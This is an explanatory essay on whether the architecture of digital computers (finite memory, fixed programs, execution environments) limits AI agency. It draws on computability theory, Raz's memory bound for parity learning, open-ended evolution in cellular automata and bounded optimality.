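# Does the Architecture of Digital Computers Limit AI Agency? Memory, Fixed Programs and Execution Environments

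## What is fixed in a digital computer, and what agency means

A digital computer represents information as discrete symbols, nearly always strings of 0s and 1s, and changes those symbols step by step according to a program. An agent, in the loosest sense, is something that acts in its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Software companies now sell "AI agents", and some biologists and philosophers object to the name because of how computers are built. People decide how much memory a computer has, write the instructions it carries out, and maintain the hardware and operating system on which everything else depends. The objectors argue that a machine built this way cannot act on its own account, however clever its output. Other philosophers and computer scientists disagree, partly on the basis of mathematical results that are older than the electronic computer.

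### From Turing machines to stored programs

Turing introduced the standard mathematical model of computation in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to define exactly which numbers are "calculable by finite means". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a Turing machine as having a finite number of states and a tape that is infinite in one direction. Each square of the tape holds one symbol. At every step, the machine reads one square and uses a finite table of rules to determine what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on that symbol and its current state.

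A table of three rules is enough to add one to a binary number of any length. The number is written with its smallest digit first, and the machine starts on that digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves right and stays in the same state. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. Given 1 1 0 (three, in this order of digits), it leaves 0 0 1, which is four. The table never changes, yet it works even for numbers a billion digits long, because the tape stores the digits that the machine's states could not hold.

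That machine does one job, but the sixth section of Turing's paper describes a universal machine, a fixed machine that can carry out any program given to it as data. Another machine's rule table is written on the tape as a string of symbols, next to that machine's input. The universal machine's own table contains only the routine for consulting this description, which is to find the rule that matches the recorded state and symbol, make the change it prescribes, record the new state and repeat. Changing the description on the tape changes the job without changing the universal machine's table. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, regards this treatment of programs as data as the theoretical basis of later computers. The engineers who built computers in the 1940s may not have seen it that way. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, report few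 references to Turing's theory in the engineers' discussions.

Those people built the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so that a program can read and change instructions. The first widely circulated description was von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), though several of his colleagues later claimed the ideas for the whole group. The design has parts for arithmetic, control, memory, input and output. Von Neumann separated the instructions for a particular problem, which go into the memory, from the control organs, which carry out whatever instructions they find there. Both sides of the argument about agency could quote his statement that people must give the device its instructions in "absolutely exhaustive detail" and that it must then finish the job without further human help. He expected people to be necessary again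 when something broke, although he thought the device might detect and correct some faults automatically.

Suppose that memory cell 20 in such a machine holds an instruction meaning "add the number in cell 100 to the number in cell 101", and that a small register, the program counter, contains the number 20.

1. Fetch. The control unit copies the contents of cell 20 into a second register, the instruction register, and advances the counter to 21.
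2. Execute. Circuits separate the operation code ("add") from the two addresses and bring in the numbers stored there, say 7 and 5. The arithmetic unit adds them.
3. Write-back. The result, 12, goes into cell 101 and replaces the 5.

The cycle then starts again at cell 21. A jump instruction puts a different number in the counter. A conditional jump does so only if a certain condition holds, for instance if the last result was zero, so one program can take different paths on different data.

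If the program instead sends its result to cell 21, the 12 overwrites the next instruction, and on the following cycle the control unit fetches it and carries out whatever operation the number 12 encodes. Nothing in the cell marks its contents as a number or an instruction. Haigh and colleagues point out, however, that in the 1945 design one of the 32 bits in each word of memory flagged it as program or data, and a program that wrote to an instruction could alter only the address inside it. Later designs dropped the restriction. John Mauchly, one of the engineers who worked on the EDVAC, valued letting instructions modify other instructions because it saved the operator from writing out every variation by hand. Programmers have long regarded self-modifying code as bad practice, but operating systems still rely on overwriting code in memory, at least to load the next program.

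### What people settle and what a running program can change

In an ordinary computer of today, the division looks roughly like this.

| Part | Who settles it | What a running program can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits and instruction set | Chip designers | Almost nothing |
| Memory size | Whoever buys or rents the machine | Request a larger share, up to what the machine has |
| Operating system | Its developers and administrators | Alter it only with an administrator's rights |
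| Permissions | An administrator, or the user who starts the program | Change those that its present permissions cover |
| Data in its own memory | The program, from its inputs | Change them freely |
| Its own code | Programmers, at the start | Rewrite it where the operating system allows, or write a new program and start it |
| Files | Users and programs | Create, change and delete them within its permissions |
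| Other machines | Their owners | Send them messages, and run programs on them if the owner (or a security flaw) lets it |

The top two rows describe physical facts about the machine. The next two mostly describe settings, many of which an administrator could change in a minute. Both kinds belong to the execution environment, which is everything that runs a program but that the program does not supply itself: hardware, operating system, allotted memory, permissions and power. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for a process, which is a running program. The operating system allots it memory, processor time and access to files regardless of its purpose, and the process either works within those limits or ends.

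A language-model agent is a more complicated program running on the same kind of computer. Its central part is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. The network's weights are the numbers inside it that are set by training and usually stay fixed in use, so Foster treats the model at that stage as a fixed function. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at one step. Its maximum length is fixed, but its contents change all the time. An ordinary program runs around the model and handles context management, the rules for dropping, summarising, storing and restoring text. This program can also operate tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a command line, when the model's output calls for them.

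In each round of work, the surrounding program assembles a text from its standing instructions, the user's goal, notes from earlier rounds and the latest results. The model then produces more text. If that text contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the outcome to the text and starts the next round. The model retains nothing between rounds, so information carries over only when the program puts it back into the text.

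The hardware stores a model's weights as ordinary data, so a program with the right permissions could overwrite them, whereas no program can change the circuits. The weights stay fixed because the people who deploy the model have decided that they should.

Foster divides such an agent into a goal, a memory, an interface to the environment and a "policy generator", which works out what to do using reasoning supplied by the language model. He contrasts agents with older software by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The agent still consists of processes, and he does not suggest otherwise. It can combine its tools in ways that nobody foresaw, but only within the limits of its possible actions, interfaces, permissions and computing budget.

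The boundaries of this kind of system are also less clear than those of a chip. An agent can write code and use it at once, but Xie (2026) observes in *Dalek* that the file system, the loader, a deployment script or a human operator determines whether that code then counts as part of the agent, survives a restart or passes to a copy. Xie objects that agents can already generate new structure, while the authority to define what constitutes the agent remains outside them.

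### Two senses of agency

Philosophers have usually taken deliberate human action as their model of agency. Pacherie (2026) writes in *Agency* that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. Two simpler notions matter for computers, and much of the disagreement arises because people use the same word for both.

Functional agency is the capacity to choose actions that bring about goals in a range of circumstances, wherever the goals came from. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide it into seven capacities: representing the environment and one's own options, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding between them, planning and monitoring, learning from differences between expected and actual outcomes, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Each comes in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost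 none of them. A sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, has a few, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner have some claim to being agents. They acknowledge that people still set most of the goals of present AI systems, but do not think agency inherently involves goals set from outside.

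Organismic agency is narrower. It means acting for goals that arise from a system continuously producing and maintaining itself, as living things do. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the most exact account, which requires a system to meet three conditions.

The first is individuality, which means that the system has to mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by making its own membrane and continually repairing it. A gas does not, because it has a boundary only when a container holds it. Nor do a desk, a lamp and a pen, which make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

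Next, the system must be the source of its activity, which the authors call interactional asymmetry. A kitten that its mother warms is an individual, and it benefits, but the mother does the acting. The condition turns out to be awkward to state precisely. Spending energy will not do as a test, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not do much better, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent changes the terms on which it interacts:

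dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p, during some interval T. The diver's leg muscles do this at the edge of the cliff, and gravity causes the rest of the dive.

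The last condition is that the system acts by norms of its own. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the patient's body and moves the patient's hand, but nobody counts it as an action, because it isn't guided by any aim of the patient's. A norm also requires that failure be possible. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, but a cell can fail to keep its chemistry within bounds, and then it dies. The cell's norm comes from this precariousness. Each of its processes depends on others in the network and would run down in isolation, so some things that happen to the cell are good or bad for its own continuation. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions, and *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a widely accepted paradigm case of agency.

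The word "organismic" can mislead, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that their conditions do not mention being alive. Self-sustaining patterns in a nervous system, or even social habits, might in principle qualify. The criterion is where the norms come from, and the bacterium meets it better than the vacuum cleaner does, even though the vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a flat.

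### The dispute, and three kinds of claim

The argument that architecture limits agency starts from the top half of the table. People supply a computer's instructions, targets and execution environment, and its memory is finite. On this view, its designers have also settled in advance every category it can distinguish. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so a program does nothing to produce or maintain the hardware it runs on. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, concludes that an algorithm either acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all.

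The case against an architectural limit on agency starts from the universal machine, a fixed mechanism that can run programs nobody listed beforehand, including programs that change as they run. Learned systems also owe much of their behaviour to data and feedback, which is why Chai and Railton call the idea that a program yields only what people build into it "increasingly out of date". And if agency does not require life, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, then being a machine does not by itself rule out agency.

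These arguments contain claims of different kinds. One kind, a computability claim, is that no program of any size could do a certain thing. The best-known example is the halting problem, where no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Tamburrini (1998) explains in *Turing machines* that such results are absolute limits on computing agents if Turing was right that his machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure.

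A resource claim is a claim that something cannot be done within a given amount of memory, time or energy. For example, a program that tries every possible 128-bit encryption key is easy to write, but at a billion billion keys a second it would take about ten trillion years to finish.

A constitutive claim is a claim that a system's behaviour, however capable, would not count as its own action. For example, a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees, but the householder chose that temperature, and making the thermostat more accurate would not bring it any closer to choosing it.

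Arguments often shift from one kind of claim to another without notice. One example is "A computer only does what its program tells it to", a version of which goes back to Ada Lovelace in 1843. It may mean that there is some behaviour no program can produce, that a program rich enough to produce it would be impractical to write and run, or that whatever the computer does is really the programmer's doing. A mathematical proof could settle the first claim, and a calculation of the memory and time required could settle the second. Neither could settle the third, which depends on what we should count as action.

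The related debate about machine consciousness has the same problem. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections by the level at which each applies (what a system computes, which algorithm it uses, or what it is physically made of) and by whether the objection, if correct, would make digital consciousness impossible, difficult, or neither. It finds that a single label often covers several objections. "Enactivism", a family of views that ties mind to bodily activity, can mean that consciousness involves an interaction with the world that no computer could calculate, that it needs analogue processing which a digital machine can only emulate, or that it occurs only in living things. A faster or larger computer would answer none of these objections, but a system that combined analogue and digital hardware might answer the second.

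## What a finite memory rules out

A bit has two possible values, so n bits have 2^n possible patterns. If n counts every bit that affects what a computer does next, in its registers as well as its main memory, then the computer has at most 2^n states. Suppose that it is deterministic, so that its present state settles the next one, and closed, so that nothing reaches it from outside. Someone who wrote down its states one after another would have to write one of them a second time by line 2^n + 1 at the latest. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, so from then on the machine goes round the same loop for ever. (A machine that has halted is in a loop of length one.)

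A machine with three bits of memory has eight states, which can be numbered 0 to 7. If its rule is "add one, and go from 7 back to 0", the machine visits all eight states before repeating one, which is the longest possible loop. If the rule is "square the number, add one, and keep the remainder after dividing by 8", a machine that starts at 0 goes to 1, then 2, then 5, and after that alternates between 2 and 5. Every other starting point leads to the same pair. The loop can therefore be much shorter than the upper limit of 2^n states.

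A computer with 64 GiB of memory has 2^39 bits, or about 550 billion. Its memory therefore has 2^(2^39) possible states, a number with about 165 billion decimal digits. A machine that had taken a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would by now have taken about 4 × 10^35 steps, a number with 36 digits. That is too few for a counter of 120 bits, or 15 bytes, to return to zero. A closed machine with gigabytes of memory must repeat itself eventually, but unless its program happens to have a short loop, this will take far too long for anyone to observe.

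The argument also depends on the machine being closed, meaning that it receives no input while it runs. Suppose the three-bit machine receives the result of a coin toss at every step, and adds one on heads but stays where it is on tails. It still has only eight states, but it may never settle into a repeating sequence of them. Any computer with a keyboard or a network connection is open in this way. Finite memory still limits how many input histories such a machine can distinguish. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and if two histories leave it in the same state, it will respond identically to the same later inputs.

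### Equal numbers of a's and b's

Textbooks usually illustrate this limit with strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The machine reads a string once, from left to right, and then accepts or rejects it. Suppose a machine with N states accepts all of these strings and rejects all others. If we run it N + 1 times from its starting state, on one a, then two, and so on up to N + 1, there are more runs than states. By the pigeonhole principle, two of the runs, with i and j a's, must end in the same state. If we then add i b's to both, the machine reads the same symbols from the same state, so it accepts both strings or rejects both. But only the first has equal numbers of a's and b's, so the machine is wrong about one of them.

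A three-bit counter that adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b and accepts at zero will accept nine a's followed by a single b, because the ninth a brings the count back to 1 and the b returns it to zero. A better program might get that string right, but it would fail on another. The proof covers every program because it doesn't depend on what the program does.

This limit rarely matters in practice. A 64-bit counter fails only when the string has more than about 18 billion billion a's, and reading that many at a billion symbols a second would take 585 years. Each extra bit doubles the length the counter can handle. Compilers face a very similar problem when checking that the brackets in a program match, and nobody nests brackets that deeply. The limit also concerns resources rather than computability, because the same short program is correct at any length for which it has enough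 memory.

### Storage that grows

The linear bounded automaton lies between a machine with fixed memory and a Turing machine. It is a Turing machine that must stay on the part of the tape that holds its input. Some definitions allow it a fixed multiple of that length, which makes no difference to what it can recognise. To check whether a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's, it can cross out the first a, move right to the first remaining b, cross that out, go back and repeat, and accept if the a's and b's run out together. It writes its marks over the input, so it needs no further space, and one finite table of rules works for inputs of every length.

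For any particular input, a linear bounded automaton has only finitely many configurations. With q internal states, k symbols and n squares of tape, the number is at most q × n × k^n. No program can solve the halting problem for Turing machines in general, but a program can solve it for a linear bounded automaton by running the automaton for that many steps. If it is still going, it has repeated a configuration and will never stop. The same method works for a closed, deterministic computer with fixed memory, so its halting problem is solvable in principle. With 64 GiB of memory, however, the number of steps has about 165 billion digits, far too many to run in practice.

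A laptop's memory does not grow with the length of the file it opens, unlike that of a linear bounded automaton, which people often describe as a more realistic model of a computer than the Turing machine. Adding a one-terabyte drive enormously increases the laptop's number of states, but the pigeonhole proof still works with a larger N, so the point of failure only moves further away. The limit disappears only if more storage is always available when the machine needs it. The storage in use can be finite at every moment, as it is in a Turing machine, which has written on only finitely many squares at any time but always has another when it reaches the end.

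*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) applies the same distinction to language models. A deterministic model with a bounded context window is equivalent to a finite automaton. When Schuurmans connected an existing model to a read-write memory, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, but only with "an unbounded external memory". He limited the software between the model and the memory to finite-state operations so that the software alone could not account for the universality.

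### Why a learner can fail for lack of memory

Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that finite memory matters at quite ordinary sizes for one simple learning problem, whereas with the a's and b's it causes trouble only at lengths that don't come up in practice.

The problem is parity learning. Somebody picks a secret string x of n bits at random. The learner then receives a stream of samples, each consisting of a random string a of n bits and a single bit b, which is 1 if a and x both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out x. If x is 101, for instance, the samples might be:

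| a | Places where a and x both have a 1 | b | What the sample tells the learner (odd = 1, even = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | first | 1 | x₁ + x₂ is odd |
| 011 | third | 1 | x₂ + x₃ is odd |
| 111 | first and third | 0 | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is even |

The first and last lines together give x₃ = 1, the second then gives x₂ = 0, and the first gives x₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. It needs roughly n samples and on the order of n² bits of memory, since it stores about n equations of about n bits each.

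A learner with little more than n bits of memory can use brute force instead. It holds one candidate for x, checks it against new samples, and moves to the next candidate when a sample contradicts it. There are 2^n candidates, so the number of samples is exponential in n.

Raz showed that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs an exponential number of samples, so below that size there is no compromise with a moderate memory and a moderate number of samples. More exactly, for any c below 1/20 there is a positive constant α such that a learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) samples finds x with probability at most on the order of 2^(−αn). If x has 1,000 bits, plain Gaussian elimination needs about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and the bound applies to learners with under 5 kilobytes. (The theorem does not give the number of samples such a learner would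 need at this length, because it leaves α unspecified.) Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager had conjectured a similar result with larger constants, which Raz points out were too ambitious.

In Raz's problem, a memory limit also limits learning because the learner loses any sample it does not store, though it can always get a new one that is just as good. In most work on the trade-off between time and memory, by contrast, the input stays available for rereading, and the space it occupies does not count as memory used.

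The learner also has to store the equations themselves, because it can't reduce the samples to a running summary, such as an average, as they arrive. Learning that x₁ + x₂ is odd leaves x₁ equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the samples give information about single bits only in combination. After k useful samples, even a compact way of writing the equations takes about k(n − k) bits, which peaks at n²/4 when k = n/2.

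Raz's proof again depends on counting states. To reach a particular memory state in which n/5 independent equations have narrowed the possibilities, the learner must many times receive a sample that happens to fit those equations. Because the samples are random, each such coincidence is exponentially unlikely. The number of coincidences required is proportional to n, so the chance of reaching any one such state is about 2^(−kn²) for some constant k. A learner with enough states would have a suitable one for any samples, but with only 2^(cn²) states and a small c, the chances of reaching them add up to a negligible total. This argument covers learners whose every state corresponds to a set of equations, and the hard part of the proof is showing that they can imitate all other learners without using too much extra memory.

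*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) reports that the bound also holds when x contains few 1s, and takes up the harder problem of learning low-degree polynomials. Rereading the samples may help somewhat. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a weaker bound that Garg, Raz and Tal proved for learners that go through the same stream twice. If the memory of such learners grows more slowly than n^1.5, they need a number of samples that is exponential in the square root of n.

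Parity is an artificial problem, and the theorem does not show that recognising faces or finding food requires quadratic memory. But it applies to any learner, whatever it is made of, including a microchip or a person trying to do the task without pencil and paper.

### Rules that respond to something outside

Most people who doubt that a finite machine could be an agent probably have in mind something like a closed loop, a system that can only run through a fixed set of patterns, while living things keep producing new ones. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) tried to define that contrast precisely in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*.

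They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment", though the organism need not be alive. The organism's evolution is unbounded if its sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, runs for longer than the recurrence time of an equivalent isolated system without repeating. The recurrence time is the maximum from the counting argument, which is 2^w steps for a row of w cells that are each either 0 or 1. The organism is innovative if no isolated system with a fixed rule can produce the same sequence from any starting state. A system that meets both conditions counts as open-ended. The second condition excludes cases in which novelty only enters from outside the part being observed, as when somebody looks at a few cells of a large automaton that follows one fixed rule throughout.

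A system with six states must revisit one of them within six steps. Under a fixed rule, each state has only one possible successor, so the sequence repeats once a state recurs. If the rule changes, the same state can lead to different successors, and the system can go longer than its recurrence time without repeating. In an illustration with six states and two rules, Adams and colleagues show a sequence that takes 13 steps to repeat.

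Their experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells. A table gives each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a string of eight bits, and there are 256 rules. The researchers joined the ends of each row to form a ring and compared a fixed rule with three ways of changing it.

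- In the first, the rule depends on the organism's own state, its present rule and the state of the environment, which is another automaton. For each triplet that appears in the organism, the program compares how common it is in the two rows. If it is at least as common in the organism, the corresponding bit of the organism's rule flips. When only the triplet 101 meets the condition, for example, rule 30 (00011110) becomes rule 62 (00111110).
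- In the second, the rule depends on the environment alone. The environment has eight cells, and their values simply become the organism's next rule.
- In the third, each bit of the rule flips at random with a probability of one half.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

| Organism's width | Fixed rule | Own and outside state, equal widths | Own and outside state, environment 2.5 times as wide | Outside state only | Random changes |
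| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

The zeros for fixed rules follow from the definition, so the useful comparison is among the other columns. A rule that depends only on the environment does best while the organism is small, but it can't keep producing new sequences for longer than the environment does. An eight-cell environment repeats after at most 256 steps, and usually much sooner, while the organism's recurrence time doubles with every added cell. At a width of eight or more, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended cases for this kind of rule. Random changes have a different problem. Once every cell has the same value, every triplet is the same, so all the cells change together and the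 row can only be all 0s or all 1s from then on.

The combined rule scales better with the size of the organism if the environment is large enough. When the environment was half as wide as the organism, the rule produced no open-ended runs. Adams and colleagues say the rule scales better because it compares frequencies, so the same procedure can be applied to an environment of any size, and because the same pattern in the environment can have different effects depending on the organism's current state and rule.

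The evidence comes from very small systems. At equal widths, the combined rule exceeds the outside-only rule only at seven cells, and the percentages fluctuate. Almost all the runs with changing rules passed the innovation test, except in the smallest systems with the combined rule, so that test excludes little here. The researchers suggest that a comparison with a wider range of fixed rules would be stricter.

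In a more recent study, *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026) simulated larger networks, with 100 on-off nodes, for a million steps. They used a different measure, a score that is higher when a network spends time in several different long cycles. Ordinary deterministic networks settle into one cycle and score practically zero. Occasionally switching between two sets of rules raised the score in uniform, sparsely connected networks, but not in networks with uneven connections and irregular timing. Randomly changing individual rules produced low scores in both, which fits the earlier result. The researchers conclude that dependence on the present state is "necessary but not sufficient".

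None of this separates computers from organisms. Adams and colleagues' organism and environment were both parts of one digital simulation. With seven cells in each row and eight bits for the changing rule, the pair has 2^22 joint states, about four million, so the whole system must repeat itself within that many steps. Some of the organisms inside it still met the definition of open-ended evolution, which Adams and colleagues say "can only be a property of a subsystem". Both an animal and a computer that receives data from the world are subsystems in the required sense.

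### Brains are finite too

Anyone who argues from finite memory to a lack of agency has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to a brain. On standard physical assumptions, a region of limited size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. A bound that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981 limits an object with the size and mass of a human brain to a few times 10^42 bits. Brains use far less than that, but the pigeonhole proof requires only that the limit be finite.

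Even if the brain is not digital, noise limits how many voltage levels a nerve cell can use. The voltage across the cell's membrane varies continuously, so in principle it could take infinitely many values, but a difference in voltage can influence what happens next only if it stands out from the random noise in the cell. If the range is 100 millivolts and differences below a tenth of a millivolt are lost in the noise, there are about a thousand usable levels, or ten bits.

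Brains are also noisy and open to the world, so they need not enter a repeating loop. A computer that takes readings from a camera, or from the hardware noise source that many processors contain, need not do so either. The biosphere is finite too, but López-Díaz and colleagues call its evolution "effectively open-ended" because there are so many possible forms that life shows no sign of running out of them.

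Neither sense of agency requires unlimited memory. Chai and Railton's seven capacities come in degrees, and none of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions concerns the number of states. The bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient only needs to compare the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier. A large memory is not what makes something an agent, since a cheap phone has far more memory than the bacterium but no better claim to agency.

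A small memory weakens functional agency in one respect, because it limits learning, which is one of Chai and Railton's capacities. Raz's theorem means that learners with too little memory can't learn certain things in any reasonable time, whatever program they follow. The remedy is more memory, which organisms and computers get in different ways. An animal grows its nervous system from what it eats, while a computer needs somebody to buy and install more memory. The difference is in who supplies the memory, and it would remain even if the supply were unlimited.

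## How an agent acts in a world larger than its memory

A machine without enough memory for the ideal way of doing a task must still do something, and some of the programs that fit on it will do better than others. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) therefore proposed looking for the best program that a particular machine can run, a standard for artificial agents that they called bounded optimality. The usual standard had been perfect rationality, which means choosing the action with the best expected result at every moment. They argued that no real machine can meet it outside trivial settings, because the world keeps changing while the machine works out the best action. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game, for example, would find the right move, but long after its clock had run out.

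### The best program for a given machine

For a machine M, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), over all l in L_M

- M is the machine. At each time step it takes a program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, and returns a new internal state and an action.
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them.
- Agent(l, M) is the resulting behaviour, a rule that gives an action for every possible sequence of observations. It depends on M as well as l, because the same program may answer in time on a fast machine and too late on a slow one.
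- E is the environment: its possible states, where it starts, how actions change it, and which part of its state the agent observes.
- U assigns a number to every possible history of the environment, with higher numbers for better histories.
- V is the score. It is the value of U for the history that this behaviour brings about in E, or the average value if there are several possible environments.

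"Argmax" means "the l that makes this largest". (Russell and Subramanian leave U inside V instead of writing it separately.) The limits here are on resources. A behaviour is computable if some program eventually works out each action, but it is feasible on M only if some program in L_M does so in time. Far fewer behaviours are feasible than computable. A best program still exists. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most do not play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, even though nobody knows which.

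To see how memory affects the answer, suppose a delivery robot reads a room number from 1 to 4 at the front desk, then drives round a corner, out of sight of the desk. The four rooms are equally likely. Delivering a parcel to the right room scores 10, and delivering it to a wrong one scores 0. The robot can also leave the parcel in a shared locker, which always scores 6. The relevant memory is the internal state the robot carries round the corner.

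| Program | Bits needed | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store the room number and deliver | 2 | 10 |
| Store only whether it is room 1; if so deliver, otherwise use the locker | 1 | 7 |
| Always use the locker | 0 | 6 |
| Store whether it is room 1–2 or room 3–4, then guess | 1 | 5 |

With two bits of memory, the best program stores the number, but that program is no longer in L_M when the memory is cut to one bit. Storing half the information and guessing the rest is worse than storing nothing. The best one-bit program delivers to room 1 and treats the other three rooms as the same, for an average of (10 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 7. Halving the memory therefore changes the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) as well as lowering the score.

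A memory limit can also change how agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. If they play a known number of rounds with unlimited memory, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem Neyman published in 1985 about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed, finite number of states. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. Part of the reason is that a player that can't count to the last round can't plan to defect in it, although the theorem also covers automata large enough to count that far.

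### Worlds too big to learn once and for all

The robot's designer can compare all the programs in advance because the robot's world has only four rooms. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, set out in a 2024 paper, concerns worlds too large for anyone to do this. Both work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. When Javed presented the idea at a seminar, the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023) summarised it as the claim that for many problems the world is "multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent", so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, give the example of an agent that uses the World Wide Web through a computer terminal. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements and its observations are the pixels on a screen, but the web behind the screen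 is far more complex than the agent.

An agent whose memory is too small to model its whole world can still keep an approximation that works for the part it is in now, and overwrite it as conditions change. Researchers call this tracking. A walker whose notebook has room for a map of only one street can cross a city by erasing each map to draw the next. Forgetting is therefore part of doing the task well, and *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes the skill required as the ability to "ingest, retain, and eject the right information".

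Researchers who study big worlds have often created them by capping an agent's storage or the size of its network, but anyone could remove the cap. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) made the agent part of its world to obtain a limit that holds for an agent of any size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) had already described the difficulty informally. An agent that modelled its environment in every detail while inside it would have to model itself in every detail too, so the self-model alone would have to be as big as the agent.

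### An agent that its world runs

Lewandowski and colleagues begin with what they call a universal-local environment. It is universal because its laws can carry out any algorithm, and local because the same law applies everywhere and each point's next state depends only on its neighbourhood. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. To predict a cell one step ahead, you need to know the states of 9 cells, the cell itself and its neighbours. Two steps ahead takes 25 cells, and k steps takes (2k + 1)². They use the Game of Life only to prove that such environments exist, not to suggest that engineers build agents in it.

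The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite region of such an environment. Some cells hold its input, some its output and some its internal state. A function u uses the internal state and the input to compute the next internal state, and a function π uses them to compute the output. In a learning system, the internal state would be the network's weights, u the learning rule and π the policy. The grid's own law carries out both functions, so the agent needs no other computer to run it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells cover everything that can affect the internal state during one cycle, the automaton is in the usual situation of a reinforcement learner, which acts, causes the world to change and observes only part of the new state.

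The automaton occupies a finite region, so by the state-counting argument there are patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce. Because it is made of cells, it also can't read or write details smaller than its input and output regions, and the world may go through several steps while it completes one. Enlarging the agent would not permanently remove any of these limits, because any finite agent is still a small part of an infinite grid. The real universe may be finite, in which case the mathematics would not apply as it stands, but an agent that is only a part of its world still could not hold a full description of the whole.

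### Interactivity and its limits

What should such an agent aim at? Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity they call interactivity, which uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Take everything the agent has received and done so far as its past, and everything it will receive and do in the next T steps as its future. Then

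interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

An agent that outputs 0 forever has almost no interactivity, because its future is easy to describe with or without the past. An agent that tosses coins also has almost none, because its future takes a long program to describe and knowing the past does not shorten that program. Suppose instead that a machine recorded 1,000 random bits some time ago and is about to play them back. Describing its future takes about 1,000 bits without the past and very few with it, so its interactivity, the difference between the two, is about 1,000 bits. The machine also needed about 1,000 bits of memory to store the recording.

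Their first theorem generalises the link between interactivity and memory. The highest interactivity an agent with capacity C can reach lies between αC and C, give or take a constant, where α is some fraction below 1. The lower limit comes from a construction in which the agent uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller automaton, which it uses to search for the best continuation. The upper limit comes from the idea that a machine cannot generate a sequence more complex than itself.

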